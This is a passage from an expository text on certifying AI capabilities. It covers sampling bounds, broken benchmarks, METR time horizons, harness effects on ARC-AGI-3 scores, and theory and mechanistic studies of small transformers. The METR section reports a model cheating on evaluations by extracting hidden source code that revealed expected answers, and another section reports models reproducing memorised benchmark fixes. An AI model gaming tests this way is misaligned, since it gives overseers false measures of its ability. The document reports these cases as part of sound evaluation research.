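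Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true score is, so its bound is loose for systems that rarely fail. If a system fails with probability $q$, it gets through $N$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-q)^N$. This drops to 5 percent when $q$ is about $3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to bound a max-of-four network's failure rate below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality would only bound it below 22 in a thousand.

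The same rule applies to training runs. If all 151 max-of-four networks met some lower bound, one could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 2 percent of random starts produce a network that falls below it.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. If each trial takes a minute on one machine, 3 million trials take more than five and a half years. A service that handles a billion requests a day could meet that bound and still fail a thousand times daily, which is one reason to try to estimate the rate of rare failures from the network's weights.

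### Certificates from samples

Several research groups have used this arithmetic to produce certificates for language models. QuaCer-C, a method from 2024, generates questions from random paths through a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts with links between them. It then bounds the probability that a model answers such a question correctly.

*Lumos* (2025) extends the approach to other specifications. In its medical example, a program picks a random drug from a knowledge graph, then a disease that the drug treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it. Given the two diseases, the model must choose the drug from four options. The tester draws 1,000 questions and calculates a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of each possible number of correct answers. If a model got 700 right, the interval would run from about 67 to 73 percent.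 Other specifications in *Lumos* use 200 or only 50 samples.

Such a certificate is sound for the questions the program generates. But these prompts contain information about the drug and both diseases, so even a high bound would mostly reflect reading comprehension. A patient's question doesn't include that information and can be worded in any way.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) certifies something closer to a user's decision about whether to accept an answer. The model states its confidence in each answer, and the system accepts answers above a threshold and defers on the rest. The certificate limits the error rate among the accepted answers. With that limit set at 20 percent, Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, qualified to answer 99.8 percent of the questions in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a school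 science test. It qualified for 43.6 percent on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The only other pairing of model and test to qualify was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the science test.

Nothing qualified when the error limit was 10 percent. With the limit at 20 percent, Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.1 percent of the science answers it gave wrong, so it may well have met the stricter limit, but the sample was too small to establish this. Users need to know whether a refusal to certify means that the model is bad or that there is too little evidence.

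Sometimes a model's error rate makes it fairly predictable whether its outputs can be certified. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three statistical bounds on six open models and eight datasets, in 716 configurations. It first checks feasibility by comparing a model's average error with the target. If the error is above the target, theory predicts few certificates at strict targets. Relaxing the target produces more certificates on hard tasks, but the guarantee is weaker.

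### When the answer key is wrong

All these bounds assume that the scoring function $f$ is correct. If $f$ marks correct answers as wrong, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests that it can't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail.

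Those 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If no honest fix could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and this slowdown may have been due more to the tests than to the models.

Memorised answers also made some scores too high. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the model's written reasoning included a parameter from the software's later release notes, which the hidden tests required but the problem description did not. A fixed correction cannot repair the total score, because bad tests and memorised answers shift it in opposite directions.

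OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. By then, frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Software agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

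In hindsight, the score alone was reason to doubt the benchmark. If the engineers are right, only 65.9 percent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14 percent of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of all tasks. To pass the other broken tasks, a model would have had to guess a requirement that the prompt omitted or misstated, or already know it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

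### Tasks too short for the model

A test can have a perfect answer key and still run out of hard questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works. Nor does a horizon of two hours mean an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent only on the remainder.

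*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to locate $h$. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer, and The Decoder counts five that take 16 hours or longer. If a model solved all five, and they were a random sample of such tasks, the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate would be only 55 percent. METR runs each task six times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but doesn't add tasks. It now calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

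The time horizon measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depends on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) evaluated the model in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

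The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) suggests in a March note that correcting for noise in these times could lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

### Does the benchmark measure what it names?

Better tasks and times would not settle what a time horizon measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about replacing human workers. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. He also objects that METR's human comparison group is small and unrepresentative. METR concedes most of the first point. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, because an experienced employee would already know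 the code. Its follow-up research found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies and concludes that it greatly overstates the length of research task that models can handle. OpenAI's figures also suggest this. Its agents succeeded on 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, though METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more that spring. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated its task lengths differently and its staff chose which tasks to give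 the agents.

The benchmark ranks models on self-contained software tasks, and large differences between them are probably real, so Witkin goes too far in doubting that it measures anything of substance. But it is a poor basis for claims about how long a project a company could leave to a model. METR has begun to widen the range of tasks. The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

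### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize obtained two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize runs the benchmark and has no connection with the Alignment Research Center.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness.

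Both scores are correct, but they belong to different systems $M$. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fair. The Adapter is closer to what a customer would use. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

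OpenAI had made the same complaint in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to its weights, when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed old history instead of deleting it. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its point is a good one, since a player who forgets every plan after each move will look worse than one who remembers.

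Finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. If $\pi$ stands for any such arrangement, the model's full ability on a task is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M_{\pi}(t))\right]$$

A test of one arrangement gives a lower bound on this maximum, if the model didn't cheat or remember the answers. An upper bound would require testing every possible arrangement. So a test result can establish that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. This is a problem for safety, where the most important claims are often that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on other benchmarks and the general trend because its own measurement was too uncertain.

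Trying many prompts creates a smaller statistical problem, because the best of 100 prompts on one sample may have scored highest partly by luck. To keep a one-point margin of error for all 100 at once, the tester needs about 41,500 samples rather than 18,400. The tester can instead choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure it on another. METR does this when it adjusts a model's tools and software before the main run.

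### When the inputs change

Suppose a tester avoids all these mistakes and has a sound bound for $D$. In use, the inputs will come from some other distribution $D'$. If the correct answers stay the same and scores lie between 0 and 1, the most that anyone can deduce from the test is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[f] \ge \mathbb{E}_{D}[f] - \mathrm{TV}(D, D')$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If 5 percent of the inputs in use are of a kind that never occurs under $D$, and the rest follow $D$, the distance is 0.05 and a guarantee of 99 percent falls to 94 percent. If all of them are new, the distance is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero. Testers rarely know the distance, because it depends on future inputs.

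The actual loss can be small or severe. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* took confidence thresholds chosen on the school science questions for a 20 percent error limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-14B slightly exceeded the limit, with errors in 21.3 percent of accepted answers. The error rate was 30.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.6 percent for Llama 3.1-8B.

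If a language model got 18,400 random ten-digit sums right, that would be an excellent certificate for ten-digit sums, but it would not cover eleven-digit sums, which the test did not include. The model might fail on those, as Zhao and colleagues' one-layer adders did on longer sums, and more samples from the same $D$ would not reveal the problem. Trusting the model with longer numbers would require evidence about how it adds, for instance that it handles each carry by the same steps wherever the carry occurs.

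## Deriving a capability from theory in small models

Theorists have derived a few capabilities mathematically, in networks far smaller than any commercial model or under idealised training. The best-developed examples are learning a linear rule from examples in a prompt, modular addition (adding as on a clock face), and applying a skill to inputs longer than those seen in training. Each derivation simplifies the network, the data or the training, and these simplifications largely determine how useful the result is to someone with a real model.

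### A regression problem inside the prompt

A language model that gets a few worked examples in its prompt can often solve the next one, although its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022 Garg and colleagues reduced it to a problem simple enough to analyse. Each prompt listed pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ that followed a hidden linear rule, $y = w^{T}x$, and ended with a query $x_q$ with no answer. Every prompt had a new $w$. After training on many such prompts, transformers gave answers very close to those of ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule to data.

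A single attention layer can do much of this work, even without the softmax. Write the prompt as a matrix with one column per example:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Linear attention then computes

$$f(E) = E + \tfrac{1}{N}\, W E \left(E^{T} B E\right)$$

where $W$ combines the value and output matrices and $B$ combines the query and key matrices. Suppose that $W$ keeps only the bottom row of $E$, and that $B$ compares only the $x$ parts, through some matrix $A$:

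$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $WE$ now holds the answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and a zero. The last column of $E^{T}BE$ holds the comparisons $x_i^{T}Ax_q$. The bottom-right entry of the output serves as the prediction, and it comes to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^{T} A\, x_q$$

Compare this with gradient descent on the same examples. Start from $w = 0$ and use the squared loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w^{T}x_i - y_i)^2$. Its slope at zero is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step with learning rate $\epsilon$ gives

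$$w_1 = \frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1^{T}x_q = \frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^{T}x_q$$

This is the attention formula with $A = \epsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The layer carries out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt while its own weights stay fixed.

Von Oswald and colleagues published a construction of this kind in 2022. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, supplied the missing part. They assume that the inputs follow a bell curve with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, that the hidden rules $w$ also follow a bell curve, and that the loss is an average over infinitely many prompts. They replace gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small, and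 start from small weights of a particular form. Under these assumptions, training converges to the lowest possible loss, and the matrix $A$ ends up as

$$A = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \tfrac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\, I$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. This is a gradient step with a learning rate adapted to the spread of the inputs in each direction.

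The proof is difficult because the loss is not bowl-shaped, so training could get stuck short of the minimum. From the chosen start, the blocks of weights that the solution doesn't need stay at exactly zero, which leaves $d^2+1$ coupled equations for inputs with $d$ coordinates. Every global minimum of the remaining problem gives $\Gamma^{-1}$. Zhang and colleagues then prove an inequality that keeps the slope away from zero along the training path until the loss reaches its minimum, so training can't stall before then.

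The formula gives fairly exact predictions. For example, if the inputs have 20 independent coordinates of variance 1 and each training prompt has 100 examples, then $\Gamma$ is 1.21 times the identity. Even with an infinitely long test prompt, the model's answers are then 1/1.21 of their correct size, or about 17 percent too small. Only longer training prompts can remove this error.

The formula also shows how the layer behaves when the data change. If the answers in the prompt are noisy, or follow a curve, its predictions approach those of the best linear rule. The query may come from a different distribution than the examples, provided that the prompt is long. But the predictions are wrong if the scale of the example inputs changes. Suppose that $x$ is a single number, that training inputs had variance 1, and that training prompts were long enough to make $A = 1$. For the examples (1, 3)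 and (−1, −3), the average of $yx$ is 3, which is the right slope. The examples (2, 6) and (−2, −6) follow the same rule, but now the average is 12, four times too large. Least squares would get 3 again by dividing by the average of $x^2$ in the prompt, which is 4, but the attention layer divides by the average from training, which is 1 and is fixed in its weights.

Varying the scale during training doesn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues prove that training still converges, but the model then has to use the same $A$ for every prompt. In one of their examples, with exponentially distributed variances, the predictions average a third of the correct value.

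The proof depends heavily on leaving out the softmax, because without it the prediction is a simple polynomial in the weights. For a realistic architecture, Zhang and colleagues had to rely on experiments, in which they trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs. These networks handled moderate changes in variance, but those trained on a fixed covariance failed when the test variances were four or nine times as large. Training on varied covariances helped, though at nine times the variance the networks still did worse than least squares. The error also jumped when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the position vectors are the cause, because training doesn't adjust them for positions beyond the length of the training prompts. The one-layer model has no position vectors, so no one could have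 predicted this problem from its theory.

The theory also came after the main observations, since Garg and colleagues had already reported the success on ordinary prompts and the failure on rescaled inputs. The proof adds a reason why one mechanism produces both.

### Why training arrives at waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the waves in clock-face addition for a network with one hidden layer. The network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo a prime $p$. Each neuron contributes

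$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

to the score of each possible answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of $p$ weights. The activation function is the square, not ReLU.

The derivation is based on finding the network with the largest margin, instead of following training step by step. A network's margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, on the input where this gap is smallest. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size. In 2019 Colin Wei and colleagues proved that if the loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the weights with the lowest loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Morwani and colleagues find the network with this margin in four steps.

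1. They replace the smallest gap with the average over all $p^2$ inputs, and the highest wrong score with the average wrong score. Both changes can only make the margin look larger, so the result is an upper limit. Averages also add up over neurons, so they can optimise one neuron at a time.

2. They write $u$, $v$ and $w$ as sums of waves, using the discrete Fourier transform. A neuron's average margin is then proportional to
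$$\sum_{j=1}^{p-1} U_j V_j W_{-j}$$
where $U_j$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in $u$, and likewise for the others.

3. They show that a neuron does best with a single frequency. Each term is a product of three strengths, while the limit on size applies to their squares. Splitting the budget evenly between two frequencies divides each strength by $\sqrt{2}$ and each product by about 2.83, so the two products together come to only 71 percent of the original.

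4. They combine $4(p-1)$ of these neurons into a network in which every input has the same gap and all wrong answers tie. The averages in the first step then equal the worst cases, so this network reaches the upper limit. Any other network that reaches it must also consist of single-frequency neurons.

It follows that $u$, $v$ and $w$ in every active neuron are cosine waves of one shared frequency, that all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies occur somewhere in the network, and that the margin is

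$$\gamma^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}$$

For $p = 71$, this gives 35 frequencies and a margin of about 0.00046 when the weights have total size one. Some weights that don't use pure waves also get every sum right, but with a smaller margin.

When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks, the margin rose towards the predicted value, and nearly all the Fourier power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. They also trained ReLU networks with the ordinary penalty on squared weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. In those networks the strongest frequency typically had around 90 percent of the power, so the waves seem to appear in more realistic designs too, though they are less pure.

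The proof needs no measurements from a trained network, so logically it is an explanation from first principles. But it came after the fact. Nanda and colleagues had already found waves inside a trained transformer, and Morwani and colleagues set out to explain them. Knowing the answer helps when choosing assumptions. The squared activation makes a neuron's score a product of three weights. The penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, an unusual choice that matches this product and makes the fourth step work.

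The theorem assumes that the training data contain every pair of numbers, which leaves no new sums to test. It therefore explains how the network adds, but not why a network trained on half of the pairs might add the other half correctly. It also describes the best possible weights without proving that gradient descent reaches them.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyzes the course of training instead. It considers a similar network with squared activations and encodes the numbers with a mixture of three waves of different strengths. The network learns the waves one at a time. Before learning the next wave, it stays for a while near a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is close to zero although lower losses exist. The paper notes that researchers have found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic. Neither derivation explains those models, since neither covers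 a transformer or training on text.

### Which skills carry over to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to predict from the task alone whether a skill will carry over to inputs longer than those in training. The test is whether the task can be written as a program in C-RASP, a deliberately limited programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced earlier that year.

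A C-RASP program can check which symbol stands at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". For example, this program decides whether a string contains at least as many $a$'s as $b$'s:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_a(i) &= \#[\,j \le i\,]\; Q_a(j) \\
C_b(i) &= \#[\,j \le i\,]\; Q_b(j) \\
L(i) &= \left(C_b(i) \le C_a(i)\right)
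\end{aligned}$$

$Q_a(j)$ is true if the symbol at position $j$ is an $a$, and the answer is the value of $L$ at the last position. Attention suits this kind of counting because a head that attends equally to the preceding tokens computes the fraction that meet a condition. The version that Huang and colleagues use can also access the position a fixed distance back and check a position's remainder on division, such as whether it is odd or even, but it cannot access an arbitrary distant position.

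Their theorem concerns an idealised training procedure that, for each length $n$, picks a transformer of near-minimal complexity from those that are correct on every input up to length $n/2$. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends only on where they are. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all $n$ above some length $N_0$, every transformer picked this way is correct on inputs up to length $n$. This holds because a cap on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails on some input, and the procedure rules it out once the training inputs are long enough to include that failure.

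Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program exists for some tasks. Suppose Alice holds the first half of a string and Bob holds the second. Alice can send Bob the information needed for a counting procedure in a very short message, because a count of up to 1,000 fits in ten bits. But if Bob has to reproduce her half, and it consists of 1,000 random bits, she has to send all of them. No C-RASP program can therefore copy arbitrary strings. Nor can one add numbers of arbitrary length, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it. A program can copy a string if no symbol occurs twice, because it can find the current symbol in the original and look up the one that follows.

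Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. They trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if every output was right. Five of the tasks and 13 of the languages have programs, and they proved that none exists for the other seven problems. They reported that all 25 outcomes matched the predictions. One of the failures was on a language that looks trivially easy to a person, made up of strings of $a$, $b$ and $e$ in which the last symbol other than $e$ is a $b$.

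That record is impressive, with some qualifications. Most of the outcomes were already known from earlier experiments, so the theory mainly organised existing results, though it did so better than its rivals. Dot-depth, a standard measure of a language's complexity, would have badly misled researchers, since transformers succeeded on a language of depth 12 and failed on one of depth 2. Huang and colleagues also chose the network size and learning rate by performance on lengths 51 to 100. Except with the largest networks, they averaged only runs that had reached perfect accuracy on the training lengths. Their results therefore show what a successful run does under favourable settings, but not how often training succeeds.

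Some of Zhao and colleagues' adders handled 40-digit sums after training on at most 35 digits, although addition has no C-RASP program. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem. When no suitable solution exists, the theorem guarantees failure only on test inputs sufficiently longer than the training inputs, and five extra digits may not be enough. The way the digits are written out can also make addition easier to generalize to longer numbers.

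Parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of $a$'s, is a more troublesome case. Parity has no program, and transformers fail to extend it to longer strings, as expected. But if the string may contain at most $k$ $a$'s, for some fixed $k$, a program can list the even numbers up to $k$ and check whether the count is one of them, so transformers should succeed. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that transformers fail even when $k$ is only 50.

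Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the amount of data needed. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of training strings sufficient for success grows exponentially with the length of the program. Earlier bounds were doubly exponential. For a program of length 10, ignoring constants, the new bound is roughly $2^{10}$ instead of $2^{1024}$. The bound is smaller because if two short programs disagree on some string, they disagree on one with a short description, such as "$a$ repeated 1,000 times, then $b$", and there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. The program for restricted parity has to list all the even numbers, so its length grows with $k$, and the bound on the data grows exponentially with $k$. A program that checks for more than $k$ $a$'s only needs to contain the number $k$, which has few binary digits. In their experiments, transformers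 trained on this counting task generalized almost perfectly to longer strings.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An upper bound shows how much data is enough, not how much training needs, as Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge. Huang and colleagues' transformers also learned to sort lists of numbers from a vocabulary of 150. A sorting program has to mention all 150 numbers, so it is also long, yet the transformers generalized well, so program length can't be the only thing that separates easy tasks from hard ones.

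*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) widens the range of tasks with an extension called C\*-RASP, which allows the vocabulary to grow with the input. Its guarantee still relies on an idealised learner. The original theorem covers transformers with either no position vectors or a learned vector for each position, but not the rotary encodings common in current language models. It also assumes training from scratch on a single task, so it can't be used to predict how a model trained on text will handle longer sums.

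### Three questions for a theoretical claim

Simon and colleagues list seven qualities they want from a theory of deep learning, including support from simple, repeatable measurements and openness about where the theory breaks down. When someone claims to have derived a capability, a reader can use these qualities to check whether they name a measurable quantity, predict it in advance, and state where the prediction stops holding.

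The claim that "training favours simple solutions" is too vague to test because it doesn't define simplicity. A testable prediction is that every neuron will put its Fourier power into a single frequency, since anyone with the weights can calculate the share of each neuron's power at its strongest frequency.

Predicting a capability in advance is harder, because theorists usually start from something an experimenter has already noticed. A reasonable substitute is to derive a consequence that nobody had checked when the theory was written. Huang and colleagues did this with a task they designed, in which a single string contains three interleaved sequences and the transformer has to find the more common bit in each. A C-RASP program can solve it using each position's remainder when divided by three, and transformers with position vectors did generalize to longer strings.

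Small models take little compute to train, which makes it easy to try this on a new task. A C-RASP program can find the largest number in a list by counting how often each value occurs and choosing the value that occurs at least once while no larger value occurs. A transformer trained on lists of up to 50 numbers should therefore also be accurate on lists of 150, and someone could record that prediction before training the network. The prediction doesn't extend to the max-of-four networks, because their training included only lists of exactly four numbers.

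The regression result does best on the last question. Its formula gives both the condition for failure and its size. If the example inputs are $c$ times larger than in training, the answers are $c^2$ times too large. C-RASP is much weaker, because the theorem guarantees that a threshold $N_0$ exists without giving its value. For the full language, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that no algorithm can calculate how long the training inputs have to be. So if the transformer trained on lists of 50 numbers did badly on lists of 150, a defender of the theory could reply that the training lists were too short.

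## Finding the mechanism and testing the account of it

A transformer trained on text is far too complicated for derivations like these, and even a small network may learn a task in a way that no theorist thought of. Researchers therefore usually train the network first and then study how it works. In this experimental work, called mechanistic interpretability, they disable or swap parts of the network and see how its answers change. A complete study has five steps.

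1. Choose a behaviour and a way to score it.
2. Split the network into parts, such as attention heads, neurons, or directions in the space of activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next).
3. Form a hypothesis about which parts produce the behaviour and what each of them computes. Researchers call this subset of parts a circuit.
4. Intervene on the parts. Ablation removes a part's contribution or replaces it with something uninformative. Patching replaces its activations with those from a run on a different input.
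5. Predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried, and then try it.

The last step matters because it is easy to make up a story that fits results one has already seen.

### Addition on a dial with 113 numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, the network should output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

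The first clue was in the embedding matrix. A Fourier transform, which shows how much of each frequency a list of values contains, found noticeable amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies in the embedding. The later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each such frequency $k$, the network represents a number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

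Nanda and colleagues' hypothesis was that the network adds numbers by adding angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or two o'clock. A network has no direct way to add angles, but it can multiply and add coordinates, and a trigonometric identity makes that enough. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, then

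$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(\theta+\varphi) &= \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi \\
\sin(\theta+\varphi) &= \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi
\end{aligned}$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these values. The output matrices then compare the sum with every possible answer $c$, and give it the score

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right)$$

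where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. When $c$ is the right answer, every cosine is 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, and a little noise could reverse the order. With all five frequencies and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Several interventions support this account:

- Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 percent, from a tiny starting value, and accuracy didn't change.
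- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm.
- The account implies that the output depends on only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73).

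Keeping only the five frequencies in the logits even cut the loss by 70 percent. The rest was evidently noise, so the account describes a network that adds slightly better than the actual one. The result is good evidence about how the network gets sums right, but the account leaves out whatever makes the network less certain of its answers.

The account also helps explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues went back through training and measured the loss with the five frequencies removed, and again with only those frequencies present. The wave-based circuit grew gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while test accuracy hardly moved. Accuracy jumped only when the network began to shed the weights it had used to memorise the training pairs. Someone who tracked these frequencies would have seen the capability developing before the jump. But Nanda and colleagues identified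 them in the finished network, and they say that they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

Their result broadly held up in networks of other sizes and with other moduli, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the modulo-113 findings as a special case of a more general account. Morwani and colleagues' margin argument gives a reason why training would favour such waves.

### A rival algorithm

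A network can also get every sum right without adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. One network, with ordinary attention, appeared to use Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which they called the Clock. Another had constant attention, which always weighted both numbers equally, so the network could not use attention to multiply. It learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

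The Pizza algorithm begins with the same circles but takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2) \\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The midpoint's direction depends only on $a+b$, and all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre. The network has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. To do this it must double the angle, and absolute values are enough, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. A ReLU layer computes absolute values easily. The two algorithms give different scores:

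$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Clock:}\quad & \cos(w(a+b-c)) \\
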